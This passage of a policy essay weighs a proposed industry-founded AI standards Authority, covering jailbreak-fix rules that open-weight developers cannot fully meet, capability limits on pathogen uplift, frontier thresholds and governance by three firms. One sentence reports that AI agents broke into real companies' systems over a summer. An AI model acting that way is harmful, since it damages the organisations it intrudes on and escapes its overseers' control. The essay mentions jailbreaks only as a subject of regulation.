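Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are most at risk from the Authority's rules. If the Authority required every developer to fix a reported jailbreak within a week, OpenAI could change the model on its own servers. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected version but could not replace the copies already on other people's computers, so it could never fully comply. The rule would have a good safety reason, because attackers would keep using the faulty copies, but it would also remove a competitor to companies like OpenAI.

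Setting limits on what a model can do, and letting developers choose how to meet them, is a better approach to this argument than looking for bad motives, which will not settle it. For example, the Authority could limit how much a model may help a beginner make a pathogen after an attacker has removed its safeguards. An open-weight developer could pass by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. Some open-weight models would still fail, but they would fail because of a measured danger.

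The Authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. The founders did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-weight developers, though future, more capable models from them could come under its standards. This makes it less likely that the founders are trying to burden small rivals immediately, but it also means those rivals would later be subject to rules they had no part in writing. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models and could ignore an American private body, so strict rules might mainly affect Western open-weight developers.

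The founders reply that nobody else is doing the job. Congress has not passed a federal law, the White House told them to agree among themselves first, and CAISI is short of money and has no permanent leader. Huang, one of the main opponents of a federal body, also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Waiting for Congress would have been hard to defend after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

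That is a strong reason to start, but it does not justify letting three companies choose the members and set the threshold. That reason may also weaken soon, as the new Congress could revive the federal plan in January. Hassabis himself, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, seems to want wider involvement. In December he backed voluntary principles launched by King Charles and said that deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

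The founders could act on that view before they launch by publishing draft rules for comment, giving outsiders most of the votes on the frontier threshold and letting any developer appeal to a panel that the founders do not appoint. An independent appeal would probably help a company like Cohere more than a seat on a committee with three larger rivals.
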